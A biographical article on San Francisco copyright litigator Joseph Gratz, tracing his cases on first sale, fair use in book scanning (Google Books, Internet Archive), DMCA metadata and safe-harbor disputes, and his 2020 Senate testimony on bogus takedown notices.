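# Joseph Gratz: the career of a technology and copyright litigator

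## Legal background, education and first cases, 2004 to 2013

Joseph C. Gratz is a San Francisco litigator who defends technology companies in copyright, trademark and internet cases. He is a partner at Morrison Foerster and represents OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in its US copyright suits. Earlier, he defended Google's scanning of library books.

### The law behind the cases

A US copyright gives its owner the exclusive rights to copy a work, adapt it, distribute copies to the public, and perform or display it in public. It covers an author's expression, such as the wording of a novel, but anyone may use the facts and ideas in the work. Anyone who exercises one of the owner's rights without permission infringes, unless an exception applies. Much of Gratz's work concerns these exceptions.

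Fair use (17 U.S.C. § 107) is the broadest of them. It permits some unlicensed copying, and judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. For example, a newspaper critic might quote six lines of a new novel in a review. Her purpose is comment, which differs from the novelist's, and courts favor such a use as "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character. The second factor leans toward the novelist because fiction gets stronger protection than a news report. But six lines out of three hundred pages is very little, and nobody will read them instead of buying the book. If the review is harsh and sales collapse, that loss does not count against the critic, because the fourth factor concerns copies that replace the original in the market.

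Under the first sale doctrine, the owner of a lawful copy of a work may resell or lend it without the copyright holder's permission, which is why secondhand bookshops and lending libraries can operate. The doctrine does not allow the owner to make more copies.

The main protection for internet companies is the safe harbor in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It shields intermediaries (services such as hosts, marketplaces and search engines that carry other people's material) from damages for their users' infringement. To qualify, they must meet certain conditions, chiefly removing material when a copyright holder sends notice. The user can respond with a counter-notice, and anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing is liable for the harm under section 512(f).

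Many of these disputes end at summary judgment, a ruling without trial. In *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. Troy Augusto* (2008), one of Gratz's first cases, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California set out the usual test. A judge grants the motion only if there is no genuine dispute over a material fact. A fact is material if it could change the outcome, and a dispute is genuine if a reasonable jury could find for the party opposing the motion. The judge views the evidence in the light most favorable to that party. When the two sides agree on the facts and dispute only how the law applies, both often ask for summary judgment, as they did in *Augusto*.

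### Education and clerkship

Gratz earned degrees in English and Theatre from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2002 and a J.D., cum laude, from the University of Minnesota Law School in 2005. According to *Joseph C. Gratz*, a Stanford Law School conference biography, he had worked as a technical writer and an exhibit designer for a science museum, and he directed the law school musical at Minnesota. He was also Articles Editor of the *Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology*.

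In 2004, the *Minnesota Journal of Law, Science and Technology* published Gratz's student article, *Reform in the "Brave Kingdom": Alternative Compensation Systems for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing*. The article is about other ways of arranging payment when people copy files directly from one another's computers. The quoted phrase comes from Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, in which the butler Stephano looks forward to a brave kingdom where he will have his music for nothing. The journal lists a second piece by Gratz in the same issue, on internet telephony.

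In 2005–06 he clerked for Judge John T. Noonan Jr. of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. He then joined Keker & Van Nest, a San Francisco litigation firm, as an associate. The early cases in the Stanford biography include *Perfect 10 v. Visa*, in which he defended a credit card processor's win on appeal against attempts to reopen the case, and the artist Shepard Fairey's fair use dispute with the Associated Press over the Obama "Hope" poster. He himself argued the appeal in a case about secondhand CDs.

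### Promotional CDs and *UMG v. Augusto*

Troy Augusto made his living selling on eBay as Roast Beast Music Collectibles. He mostly sold promotional CDs, which record labels mail free to critics and radio stations before a release. Los Angeles secondhand shops were full of them, but collectors elsewhere could not easily find them. UMG Recordings, one of the world's largest music companies, printed a notice on most of its promotional discs. It said that the CD was "the property of the record company", that it was licensed to the intended recipient for personal use, and that it could not be resold. Some discs carried only the words "Promotional Use Only—Not for Sale."

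From at least 2004, the record industry's trade association sent eBay takedown notices against Augusto's listings on UMG's behalf, according to his motion for summary judgment, the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (Page, Gratz and colleagues, 2008). Each notice kept a listing off the site for at least two weeks, even if Augusto sent a counter-notice, and eBay suspended his account several times. In May 2007 UMG sued him over 26 listings involving eight recordings. Augusto counterclaimed under section 512(f), alleging that UMG had knowingly misdescribed his sales as infringing. Keker & Van Nest defended him with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit, and Gratz took the case pro bono.

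Both sides agreed that Augusto had sold the discs without permission, but they disagreed over who owned the discs after UMG mailed them. The first sale doctrine protects only the owner of a copy. UMG argued that the critics and disc jockeys were licensees, who held the discs on UMG's terms and had no title to pass on to Augusto when he bought them. His lawyers answered that UMG had given the discs away, and that a gift transfers ownership as completely as a sale does.

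Their motion opened with a passage from a Harry Potter novel about goblins, who believe that anything they make is theirs forever and that a buyer only rents it. The legal precedent was *Bobbs-Merrill Co. v. Straus* (1908). In that case, a publisher had printed a notice in a book that no dealer was licensed to sell it for less than a dollar. Macy's sold it for 89 cents, and the Supreme Court held that the publisher's copyright did not let it control the resale price.

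Judge S. James Otero ruled on June 10, 2008, without hearing oral argument. He held that the word "license" was not decisive and examined the "economic realities" of the mailing. Recipients could keep the discs forever. UMG kept no permanent record of who had which disc, asked for none back, and destroyed those that were returned as undeliverable or unwanted. Otero relied on *United States v. Wise*, a 1977 Ninth Circuit case about film prints. The court in that case had treated contracts as licenses when they required the print's return. It treated a contract that let an actress keep her print as a sale, even though she was barred from passing it on. UMG's notice also did not require anyone to play or review the record. Otero found that calling the arrangement a license benefited UMG only by letting it block resale, a power the Supreme Court had already denied publishers in *Bobbs-Merrill*.

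The district court also relied on a 1970 postal statute that lets people who receive merchandise they never ordered treat it as a gift. UMG objected that the statute protected only consumers and applied only when the sender demanded payment. Otero held that neither point kept the statute from applying. He reasoned that the insiders listened to the discs as any buyer would, and that UMG had chosen them because they were "consumers with influence". The notice would also have required recipients to return the discs or store them for life, which he considered a burden similar to a demand for payment.

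Augusto lost his counterclaim. *Auction of promo CDs covered under first sale doctrine*, from Internet Cases, explained that the court found UMG had sincerely believed its accusations. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a sincere belief defeats a misrepresentation claim even if the belief is wrong. The ruling therefore secured Augusto's right to sell but gave him no remedy for the suspended accounts. Jon Healey of the *Los Angeles Times* still considered it a landmark for collectors, describing it in *Federal judge OKs sale of promo CDs* (2008) as apparently "the first ringing defense of the promo market".

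UMG appealed. In their *Appellee's Brief*, Gratz, Berkowitz and von Lohmann (2009) called the license a fiction and pointed out that UMG claimed the discs on its tax returns as expenses, not as assets. They also argued that if a printed notice could defeat first sale, a publisher could stamp a textbook "for use during one semester only" and end the used-textbook trade. UMG had some support in earlier Ninth Circuit decisions, which had allowed software companies to do something similar. A customer who buys a program in a box often gets only a license to use that copy. Gratz and his colleagues argued that those decisions depended on the special nature of software, which a computer has to copy in order to run.

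Gratz argued the appeal in Seattle on June 7, 2010, four years after his clerkship on the same court. According to *Ninth Circuit* (2010), a Copyrights & Campaigns blog post written from the audio recording, the judges "practically begged" UMG's lawyer, Russell Frackman, for a way around the postal statute, but he had little to offer beyond the law's purpose and history. The blogger nevertheless thought the panel was tougher on Gratz and gave UMG "a slight edge". Gratz conceded that Augusto bore the burden of proving first sale, which seemed to surprise the court, since at least one judge had suggested that the question might be open. The concession was somewhat risky because the record held no evidence of how any recipient had reacted to UMG's notice, and missing evidence normally hurts the side with the burden.

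Augusto's prospects worsened three months later, when the same three judges ruled for the software company in *Vernor v. Autodesk*, a case about a man reselling copies of design software on eBay. They asked whether the copyright owner had specified a license, significantly restricted transfer, and imposed notable limits on use. UMG looks very likely to win under that test, because its longer notice mentioned a license, banned resale and specified "personal use only".

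The panel ruled for Augusto anyway, on January 4, 2011. Judge William Canby (2011), in *UMG Recordings v. Augusto*, confined the *Vernor* test to software users, who order and pay for their copies. UMG's recipients had neither ordered nor paid for the discs, which UMG sent without prior arrangement, did not number and did not try to track. The longer notice treated "acceptance" of the disc as agreement to its terms, but Canby refused to infer acceptance from people who had not responded. He cited an example from a standard summary of contract law, in which a man who receives an unrequested book with an offer to sell it, puts it on a shelf and says nothing has not formed a contract. The shorter notice, in Canby's view, did not even purport to create a license.

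Canby gave the postal statute more weight than the blog's account of the argument suggests. Augusto could not invoke it himself, since UMG had mailed him nothing, but it gave the original recipients the right to dispose of the discs as they liked, and that made them owners. Canby declined to adopt part of Otero's reasoning, noting that a license need not always require the copy's return. He called the burden of proof an open question and did not resolve it, because the result would be the same whichever side carried it, so Gratz's concession did not hurt his client.

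Gratz, Augusto's lead counsel, described the holding broadly in EFF's announcement: "you can't eliminate consumers' rights just by claiming there's a 'license agreement'". This was partly right, since the court treated the label as only one factor. But the decision depended heavily on the discs being unsolicited, and *Vernor* remained good law for people who buy software.

### The move to Durie Tangri

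Gratz changed firms while the appeal was pending. He signed the January 2009 brief as a Keker & Van Nest lawyer, and EFF's 2011 announcement places him at Durie Tangri, a small San Francisco litigation firm that opened in 2009. The court's list of counsel still had him at Keker. Accounts of his position at Durie Tangri differ. LawFuel's *Morrison Foerster Joined By Powerhouse IP Litigation Boutique*, a trade report, names him as a co-founder with Daralyn Durie, Ragesh Tangri and the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley. Stanford Law School's biography describes him as the firm's first associate, who later became a partner, and Law360's *Rising Star* calls him its youngest partner.

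The associate version is more credible. It dates from his time at the firm, and there was no reason for a biography written to promote him to call him an associate if he was a co-founder. It also fits Law360's description, since a first associate can become the youngest partner. He most likely joined in 2009 as an employee of the founders, when the firm opened or soon after.

### Used books and *Kirtsaeng v. Wiley*

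The *Augusto* victory came weeks after a setback for the first-sale defense. In *Costco v. Omega*, the Supreme Court divided evenly, which left standing a Ninth Circuit ruling that denied the defense to a retailer selling imported Swiss watches. The justices did not settle whether the defense covers copies made abroad. Picker (2011), a University of Chicago law professor, wrote that supporters of first sale badly wanted good news after *Costco*.

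The issue came up again in the case of Supap Kirtsaeng, a student from Thailand at Cornell. The academic publisher John Wiley & Sons had its Asian subsidiary print English-language textbooks to sell overseas at low prices. Kirtsaeng asked friends to buy them in Thai shops and mail them to him, and he resold them in the United States at a profit, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons, Inc.* The books were genuine, but section 109(a) protects the owner of a copy "lawfully made under this title", and Wiley argued that a book printed in Asia for the Asian market did not qualify.

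Wiley's reading would have affected far more than importers. A shop that bought a used paperback from a customer would have needed to know where it was printed, and might have needed a foreign publisher's permission to sell it. Powell's Books, the Oregon bookseller, and others in the trade argued against that reading in an amicus brief, which is filed by someone who is not a party to the case. Gratz wrote it with Lemley, according to the Stanford biography, and CertPool's listing of the docket names Lemley as counsel. *Joseph C. Gratz*, the biography published by his current firm, Morrison Foerster, calls it "his" brief and adds that the Supreme Court cited it.

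The Court ruled 6–3 for Kirtsaeng on March 19, 2013. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion cites the Powell's brief to show that Americans had been buying used books printed abroad since the days of Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Jefferson, and that dealers had assumed for centuries that first sale covered them. Breyer used this history as evidence of what Wiley's reading would disrupt. According to Knowledge Ecology International's commentary, he drew similar warnings from libraries, technology companies, retailers and museums. Earlier in the opinion, he had found no geographical limit in the wording of the statute or in the older judge-made rule behind it.

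## Two book-scanning cases, one won and one lost, 2005 to 2024

In July 2012, while Kirtsaeng's case was still before the Supreme Court, Gratz signed a brief for Google in a lawsuit that was almost seven years old. The Authors Guild, the largest US association of published writers, had sued over Google's scanning of library books. Augusto and Kirtsaeng had resold copies that other people made, so the first-sale doctrine could protect them. Google had made new copies of whole books, so it needed a fair use defense, and it won. Starting in 2020, Gratz defended the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, in a second scanning case. The Archive also needed fair use, but it lost.

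### Google's scans and the failed settlement

Google began the project in 2004 with the University of Michigan, the University of California and other research libraries. It scanned their books, converted the images to machine-readable text and built an index linking each word to every place it appeared. Google returned the books and let the libraries download the scans. In a separate Google program, publishers chose how much of a book to show, but Google did not ask copyright holders for permission to scan the library books. By 2013 it had scanned more than twenty million books. Most were out of print, about 93 percent were nonfiction, and at least four million were still in copyright.

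The Guild and several individual authors sued on September 20, 2005. The later plaintiffs included Jim Bouton, a former New York Yankees pitcher who wrote the baseball memoir *Ball Four*. The two sides reached a settlement in 2008 and revised it in 2009 after hundreds of objections. The settlement went well beyond search and would have let Google sell subscriptions to its database and online access to whole books. In return, Google would have paid copyright owners 63 percent of the revenue and at least $45 million for its past scanning.

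Judge Denny Chin rejected the deal in March 2011 because, in the words of the Authors Guild's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015), it was "too generous to Google". The lawsuit concerned scanning and short excerpts, but the settlement would have let Google sell entire books whose copyright owners had never agreed. Chin was especially worried about owners who did not know about the deal. The authors never got better terms, and Google eventually won the right to scan without paying them, although it could do much less with the scans than the settlement would have allowed.

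### What a searcher saw

Google (2012) explained the service in its July brief with a search for Steve Hovley, a baseball player. The Library of Congress catalog returned nothing, because Hovley was not the author, title or subject heading of any book. Google Books found dozens of books that discussed him, including *Ball Four*. Clicking that title brought up links to booksellers and libraries, a count of 34 references to Hovley, and three "snippets", strips of text about an eighth of a page long.

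Several limits kept people from reassembling a book out of these strips. Google divided each page into eight fixed snippets, which were images, so users could not copy the text. A search showed at most three snippets from a book and at most one from any page. Repeating the search brought up the same three, even on another computer. A different search term could bring up different snippets, so Google also permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. It showed no text at all from dictionaries, cookbooks and books of haiku, where one snippet might be all a reader needed. Copyright owners could have a book removed from view by filling in an online form.

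The permanent blocks covered about 22 percent of a book, and the Guild stressed that this left 78 percent open to view. Its lawyers hired researchers to find out how much a determined searcher could extract. After weeks of searching the plaintiffs' books, the researchers had extracted less than 16 percent of each one. The Authors Guild's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2014) reported 222 different snippets from *Ball Four*, with about 11,600 words. That is about 28 full pages' worth, but the snippets were scattered through the book.

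Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the appeal ruling, thought even the 16 percent figure overstated the danger. He pointed out that having every word of a book would be of little use to a reader if the words were in alphabetical order. He added that a continuous block of 16 percent would have raised "a very different question".

### The four factors in court

Daralyn Durie, Gratz, David McGowan and Genevieve Rosloff of Durie Tangri represented Google in the district court. Gratz signed the main briefs of July 2012 and August 2013, which set out the team's case for its client rather than his personal views. At the hearing, the Authors Guild's lawyer could not name a factual dispute that required a trial. On November 14, 2013, Judge Chin granted Google summary judgment (*Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc*, 2013).

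WilmerHale, a larger firm, joined Google's team on appeal, and Durie and Gratz remained on the case. WilmerHale partner Seth Waxman, a former US solicitor general, argued the appeal before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, in December 2014. The court affirmed Chin's ruling on October 16, 2015.

On the first factor, the purpose of the use, Google's lawyers argued that people read books but use Google Books to find them. They relied on Ninth Circuit decisions that had allowed image search engines to show small copies of photographs because those copies pointed users to the originals. In the August brief, Google (2013) gave the example of a search for 500 Pearl Street, the address of Chin's courthouse, which led to a book about Chinese New Yorkers. According to the book, a Chinese Civil War veteran had run a cigar factory at that address.

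The Guild replied that the real purpose was commercial. Amazon had launched a book search in 2003 with publishers' permission, and the Guild argued that Google had gone ahead without permission in order to catch up. The scans improved a search engine that brought in most of Google's $36.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2011. The Guild also wanted the court to judge each use separately. It argued that a search index did not require snippets, because the libraries' joint search service, HathiTrust, worked without showing any text.

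Both courts found the use highly transformative. To show why snippets are useful, Leval described a searcher who learns that a book mentions "Einstein" 39 times. If she sees from the snippets that Einstein is the author's cat, she can skip the book. He gave little weight to Google's profits because courts regularly find fair use in newspapers, book reviews and parodies, which also make money.

The second factor, the nature of the original works, hardly affected the result. Google pointed out that all the books were published and most were nonfiction. Leval mistakenly described all three plaintiffs' books as factual, though Betty Miles's *The Trouble with Thirteen* is a novel. But he wrote that fiction would not have changed his view.

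The third factor, the amount taken, looked worse for Google, which had copied every page. Its lawyers answered that a computer cannot search the full text of a book without having the full text. They also claimed that one search would show at most 0.0075 percent of a 100-page book. That figure was fifty times too low. Three snippets make up three-eighths of a page, or 0.375 percent of the book, which is still small. The Guild objected that Google had stored, shared and displayed far more than an index needed. Chin counted this factor slightly against Google. Leval did not, because he considered how much text the public could see rather than how much Google had copied.

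The most disputed factor was the fourth, the effect on the market. Google's lawyers said the Guild had not identified a single lost sale in nine years. Their evidence included the Guild's own advice that authors reviving out-of-print books put a whole chapter online free, because browsing promoted sales. More than 45,000 publishers let Google show longer excerpts without payment.

The Guild mainly answered that authors had lost license fees, and it cited the failed settlement as evidence that a licensing market could develop. Google called this circular because anyone who makes fair use of a work avoids paying a fee, so a missing fee cannot show that the use is unfair. The Guild's licensing expert had never seen a license for search alone.

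Chin had no doubt that Google Books increased sales. Leval was more careful, and his account is more convincing. He accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales, but held that the loss had to be significant and would often involve material that copyright does not protect. A student who needs the year Franklin Roosevelt contracted polio can find it in one snippet and never buy the biography, but the biographer has no copyright in the date. The settlement did not show that anyone would pay license fees for search, because it would have paid authors for letting the public read their books.

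The Guild also warned that hackers could steal the scans and put them online. Leval agreed that careless storage could defeat a fair use defense. But Google kept the scans on computers closed to the public internet, and the Guild's security expert had praised Google's technical staff. Leval also approved the copies that libraries downloaded. He reasoned that a library could lawfully have scanned its own books to make them searchable, so it could have Google do the scanning.

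On December 31, 2015, the Guild asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeals courts disagreed about whether a use could be transformative without adding new expression. The Court refused on April 18, 2016, without giving reasons. The refusal left Leval's ruling in force but did not make it a national precedent. Lawyers for AI companies, including Gratz, later relied on the ruling to defend the training of language models.

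Leval had limited his approval to the service as Google then ran it. He wrote that the authors' claim "would be strong" if Google had let the public read the digitized books. In a footnote to the August 2013 brief, Google's lawyers had likewise said that the case would be "very different" if people could read whole books online, which Gratz's next book-scanning client allowed.

### The Internet Archive's loans

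The Internet Archive, best known for saving web pages in its Wayback Machine, began lending scanned books in 2011. It used controlled digital lending, in which a library scans a print book and lends the scan, but never has more copies on loan than it owns in print. If the Archive owned one copy of a novel, one person could borrow the scan, usually for up to two weeks, while the print copy stayed in storage. Software ended the reader's access when the loan expired. From 2018 the Archive also counted print copies held by partner libraries, which let it lend more scans at once.

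On March 24, 2020, after the pandemic closed schools and libraries, the Archive opened its National Emergency Library and suspended this limit. Up to 10,000 people could borrow the same scan at once. Hachette, HarperCollins, Penguin Random House and Wiley sued on June 1 over 127 books. The Archive closed the emergency library on June 16, two weeks earlier than planned, but the lawsuit continued because the publishers also objected to the loans it made under the usual limit.

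Durie Tangri and EFF defended the Archive, and Gratz took the case with him to Morrison Foerster in January 2023. He argued it before Judge John G. Koeltl in the federal district court in Manhattan on March 20, 2023, and before the Second Circuit on June 28, 2024.

Because the scans were new copies, the Archive's lawyers could not rely on first sale alone. They argued that fair use should let a library do digitally what first sale already let it do in print. They pointed out that the Archive was a nonprofit, and said its technology made lending more efficient by reaching readers who could not visit a library. It had to copy the whole book, they argued, because libraries lend whole books. They also argued that someone had already paid for the print copy, and that the limit on loans meant the scan replaced that copy in circulation without adding another.

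Koeltl ruled for the publishers on March 24, 2023, four days after the hearing. He found nothing transformative in scanning a book and lending the scan to someone who wanted to read it. He also found that the Archive had done little to make sure that partner libraries took their print copies off the shelves. Strict enforcement would not have changed the result, because he found no legal basis for letting a library that owns a print book lend an unauthorized digital copy in its place. He ruled against the emergency library, which had dropped the limit, for the same reasons. In August he issued an injunction limited to books that the publishers already offered as e-books.

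The Second Circuit affirmed on September 4, 2024. Judge Beth Robinson wrote that the lending was not commercial, disagreeing with Koeltl, who had treated it as commercial because it helped the Archive attract members and donations. This did not change the result. Robinson accepted that digital lending could be more convenient, but the scans still served the same purpose as the publishers' books, letting people read them. The Archive did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

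### One book, two uses

Suppose the Archive owned a print copy of *Ball Four*. A fan who searches Google Books for Steve Hovley sees three snippets and learns that Bouton wrote about him. To read the stories, she still has to buy or borrow the book. If she borrows the Archive's scan, she can read the whole book for two weeks and doesn't need another copy. Both services scanned every page, so complete copying cannot explain why only one was lawful.

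The cases came out differently mainly because Google and the Archive used the books for different purposes. Google used Bouton's text to give people information about his book, while the Archive lent people the books themselves. This difference also decided the third fair use factor, which is how much of a work is used. Google needed a full copy to run its search but showed the public very little of it, whereas the Archive's borrowers received every page. Profit doesn't explain the outcomes, since the commercial company won and the nonprofit lost.

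The fourth factor depended on what each service could replace. Publishers had no established business in selling searches of their books, but they sold e-book licenses to libraries. HarperCollins, for example, let a library lend an e-book 26 times before it had to buy another license. A library that could offer its readers the Archive's free scan had less reason to buy a license.

The copyright owners had little direct evidence of lost sales in either case. The Archive offered two expert studies that found no harm, and the publishers had no sales figures to rebut them. Robinson did not find the studies persuasive, and the Archive had the burden of proving fair use. She inferred that a free copy of a whole book would compete with a paid one. Leval had also relied on inference in concluding that scattered snippets would not. Both inferences are reasonable, but the one against the Archive is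 less certain because its limit on loans restricted the competition. Publishers, however, sell print books and e-books separately. A library that owns the paperback normally pays again for the digital edition, and the Archive's system would have let it avoid the second payment.

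## Defending online platforms and testifying to the Senate, 2013 to 2023

Google and the Internet Archive scanned the books themselves. In most of Gratz's other cases, the client is an intermediary, and the dispute is about how far it is liable for what its users upload, such as a photograph of a house or a T-shirt design.

### Photographs without their metadata

Robert Stevens and Steven Vandel photograph houses for real estate agents. They keep the copyright and license the pictures to the agents, who upload them to databases of homes for sale. CoreLogic, one of the three big US vendors of real estate software, supplied programs that run these databases. In May 2014 the photographers sued CoreLogic in a proposed class action worth a billion dollars, according to Gratz's firm biography.

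A digital photograph usually carries metadata, which is information stored with the image but not visible in it. The camera records details such as the shutter speed, and the photographer can add a name and copyright terms. Section 1202 of the DMCA restricts the removal of such names and terms, which are known as copyright management information. CoreLogic's software saved a smaller copy of each uploaded picture and deleted the original, so that web pages would load faster. The ready-made resizing code could not read or write the camera's metadata, so the smaller copy lacked it. This was common at the time. In a 2015 test of fifteen social media sites, seven dropped the same kind of metadata, including Facebook, Instagram and Twitter.

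The district court granted CoreLogic summary judgment on several grounds. According to *Stevens v. Corelogic, Inc*, a summary by the law firm CDAS, the photographers could not prove that their pictures had contained the information or that CoreLogic had removed it intentionally. Daralyn Durie argued the appeal before the Ninth Circuit in November 2017, with Gratz as co-counsel.

The appeals court ruled for CoreLogic on June 20, 2018, solely on the statute's knowledge requirement. Section 1202(b) applies only to a defendant who knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, that removing the information "will induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" infringement. The photographers argued that without metadata someone might use their pictures undetected. Judge Marsha Berzon (2018) answered in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* that this possibility exists whenever anyone removes such information, so the knowledge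 requirement would have no effect if the possibility alone were enough.

Berzon therefore required evidence that removing the metadata was likely to lead to infringement, and that the defendant was aware of this. A plaintiff need not prove that anyone has already infringed or certainly will. One way to show awareness is through an established pattern of conduct. For example, a photographer might regularly catch copiers by searching for her name in metadata, and tell the software company so. If the company kept deleting her name, she would have the kind of evidence that Stevens and Vandel lacked. Vandel had learned of two unauthorized uses of his work, both times from an agent. Stevens testified that he had not realized he could view a web picture's metadata by right-clicking on it.

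The Ninth Circuit judges amended the opinion on August 6 (Mealey's, 2018). They added that a defendant could also be liable if it "had reasonable grounds to be aware" of the probable effect (*Stevens v. Corelogic, Inc*, 2018). This brought Berzon's test closer to the statute's wording, which does not require actual knowledge.

American Photographic Artists and Digital Justice Foundation (2019) urged the Supreme Court to take the case. They complained that Berzon had borrowed her idea of knowledge from a sex-trafficking prosecution, and that her test gave first-time violators a "free pass" because no pattern would exist yet. The second complaint overstates the ruling, since Berzon gave a pattern only as an example. Berzon concentrated on whether infringers would be harder to catch, and the groups made a better point that people may also infringe by mistake, because someone who finds a picture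 with no name attached may not know whom to ask before copying it. But Stevens and Vandel had no evidence that this had happened to their pictures either.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on February 19, 2019. The Eleventh Circuit later relied on *Stevens* to rule against a photographer who had sued a hospitality technology company. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision too, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court declines to review dismissal of copyright metadata removal lawsuit* (2023). The *Stevens* ruling became useful to other technology companies, including OpenAI, which later faced section 1202 claims.

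### Who sold the Atari T-shirts?

CoreLogic's software changed files that users uploaded, whereas Redbubble, an online marketplace, turned its users' uploads into goods. Atari, the company behind the 1970s arcade games *Pong*, *Asteroids* and *Breakout*, licenses its logo and artwork for clothing, stickers and toys. It found unlicensed versions on Redbubble and sued the marketplace in 2018 for copyright and trademark infringement. A trademark is a name or logo that identifies the company responsible for a product, and a company infringes one directly by using it to sell or advertise goods in a way likely to confuse buyers.

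An artist, Redbubble and an outside manufacturer each had a part in producing a Redbubble T-shirt. The artist uploaded a design and chose products for it from Redbubble's list. When a customer ordered a shirt, Redbubble took the payment and forwarded the order to the manufacturer, which it called a "fulfiller". The fulfiller printed the design on a blank shirt and sent it to the customer in Redbubble packaging. The tag credited an independent artist and "happy people in matching socks". Redbubble handled returns.

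In *Atari Interactive, Inc. v. Redbubble, Inc.* (2021), Atari argued that Redbubble was the seller. Judge Jon Tigar of the Northern District of California found that Redbubble carried out at least four of the five steps in a sale. But he also held on summary judgment that Redbubble had neither known of specific infringing designs nor deliberately avoided knowing. Atari had not reported any before it sued, and Redbubble immediately removed the listings named in the complaint. Tigar left a jury to decide whether Redbubble itself had sold or copied Atari's material, and whether it was responsible for what the fulfillers printed.

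For the trial, Durie, Gratz and other Durie Tangri lawyers joined two firms already on the case. On November 2, 2021, the team asked Tigar to rule for Redbubble without waiting for the jury. Redbubble (2021) argued that the artists were the sellers and the fulfillers were the makers. Under the user agreement, ownership of a shirt passed directly from artist to buyer. Redbubble's software forwarded orders automatically, no employee saw the finished product, and a fulfiller could refuse any order. Tigar had suggested earlier that Redbubble might be selling as the artists' agent, and the lawyers replied that an attorney who signs a sales contract for a client does not become the seller.

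They made a similar argument about copyright. Direct infringement requires the defendant to be the direct cause of the copying, and Redbubble's system stored and transmitted designs only when artists and customers told it to. The motion was less accurate in saying that the artist controlled the price, because Redbubble set a base amount to cover manufacturing and its own fee, and the artist added a margin.

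At the trial, Atari's licensing director called the infringement "out of control", according to Reed Smith's *Redbubble scores a significant win against video game company* (2021). The jury found for Redbubble on November 4. Morgan Lewis' *Jury Finds for Online Marketplace over Atari in Trademark Infringement Case* (2021) reports that the verdict cleared Redbubble of trademark infringement and related claims. The jury also cleared it of copyright infringement and counterfeiting.

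Atari appealed, but the Ninth Circuit left the verdict in place on July 24, 2023, in *Atari Interactive, Inc. v. Redbubble, Inc*. The judges agreed that a marketplace is liable for its users' infringement only if it knows of particular infringers or listings, not just that infringement occurs on its site. Redbubble had removed the listings that Atari reported. The judges also upheld Tigar's decision to keep some evidence from the jury, including reports that Redbubble treated itself as the principal in its sales for Australian accounting purposes.

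The judges did not decide who the seller was. They held that they had no power to review Tigar's refusal to grant Atari summary judgment on that issue, because the refusal depended on disputed facts. When they refused a rehearing that October, Morrison Foerster (2023) said the court had held that Redbubble "did not infringe", which is broader than what the court wrote. The decision was unpublished, so it set no precedent.

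Other courts and juries were less favorable to Redbubble. In a suit by Ohio State University, the Sixth Circuit reversed a summary judgment for the company, reasoning that, unlike a passive marketplace, it helped create goods that would not otherwise have existed. *IP Lawsuits Against Print-on-Demand Vendors Continue to Vex the Courts* (2021), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticized the judges for struggling to say where the line lay. In another California case, a jury found that Redbubble had violated the trademarks of the clothing brand Brandy Melville, according to Justia's *Y.Y.G.M. SA v. Redbubble, Inc* (2023). The Ninth Circuit partly vacated that judgment on the day it ruled against Atari.

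### Facebook, Instagram and UpCodes

In *Long v. Facebook*, Gratz used the DMCA safe harbor to defeat a copyright claim before the two sides had gathered evidence, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in 2021. His firm credits the case with setting the standard for how platforms remove content.

He also represented Instagram in *Hunley v. Instagram*, according to the Copyright Society's *Joe Gratz*. Two photographers sued over a tool that lets other websites embed Instagram posts. An embedded photograph appears on a news site's page, but the reader's browser fetches it from Instagram's computers. On July 17, 2023, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Instagram. Under its precedent, a website displays a copy of a picture only if it stores one. The news sites had not stored the photographs, so they had not infringed, and Instagram could not be liable for helping them.

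UpCodes is a start-up that posts building codes online. The International Code Council, which writes model codes that states and cities enact as law, sued UpCodes in New York for copying them. The case concerned whether a private author can use copyright to control a text that people must obey. According to the firm, the court accepted UpCodes' legal position on its current practices in May 2020. The firm's description does not cover UpCodes' earlier practices. The Copyright Society adds that Gratz defeated a motion for a preliminary injunction, which would have restricted UpCodes during the case.

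### Bogus takedown notices

Gratz gave the fullest statement of his own views on July 28, 2020, when he testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Intellectual Property. The hearing, part of the subcommittee's yearlong review of the DMCA, was about fair use. He wrote his testimony, *How Does the DMCA Contemplate Limitations and Exceptions Like Fair Use?* (Gratz, 2020), as a lawyer who helps intermediaries defend their users' speech. His views suited such clients, and he took much of his evidence from one of them.

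That client was Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com. It hosted Retraction Watch, a site where science journalists track unreliable research papers. Someone who wanted to suppress the site's posts about a medical researcher copied them to a fake news website, then demanded that Automattic remove the originals as infringing. Automattic complied. Retraction Watch sent a counter-notice at once, but the posts stayed down for the ten days that the DMCA requires.

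In November 2013 Gratz, representing Automattic and Retraction Watch, sued the sender of the takedown notice under section 512(f), the DMCA's provision on false notices. The notice gave an address in India that did not exist and a disconnected telephone number, and emails bounced. Gratz could not serve the complaint on anyone, so the lawsuit went no further. He told the senators that the *Wall Street Journal* had described virtually the same scheme in May 2020.

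Some bad takedown notices came from ignorance rather than fraud. In 2018 a political science professor asked Google to remove search results for a column that quoted his article to criticize it. Gratz considered the column a clear fair use. Google removed the links and restored them only after a reporter asked about them.

To show how often this happens, Gratz used Automattic's figures for the second half of 2019. The company received 4,851 takedown notices and judged that 8 percent of them targeted material that did not infringe the sender's copyright. Its rate since 2014 was almost the same, at 5,960 of 75,837 notices. Automattic's staff, rather than a court, made these judgments. The 8 percent also includes false claims of ownership and material that copyright does not protect, so it does not measure how often notices target fair use. Few other companies published comparable numbers. Sherwin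 Siy of the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, testified that about two-thirds of the notices the foundation received targeted noninfringing uses, but it received only about thirty a year.

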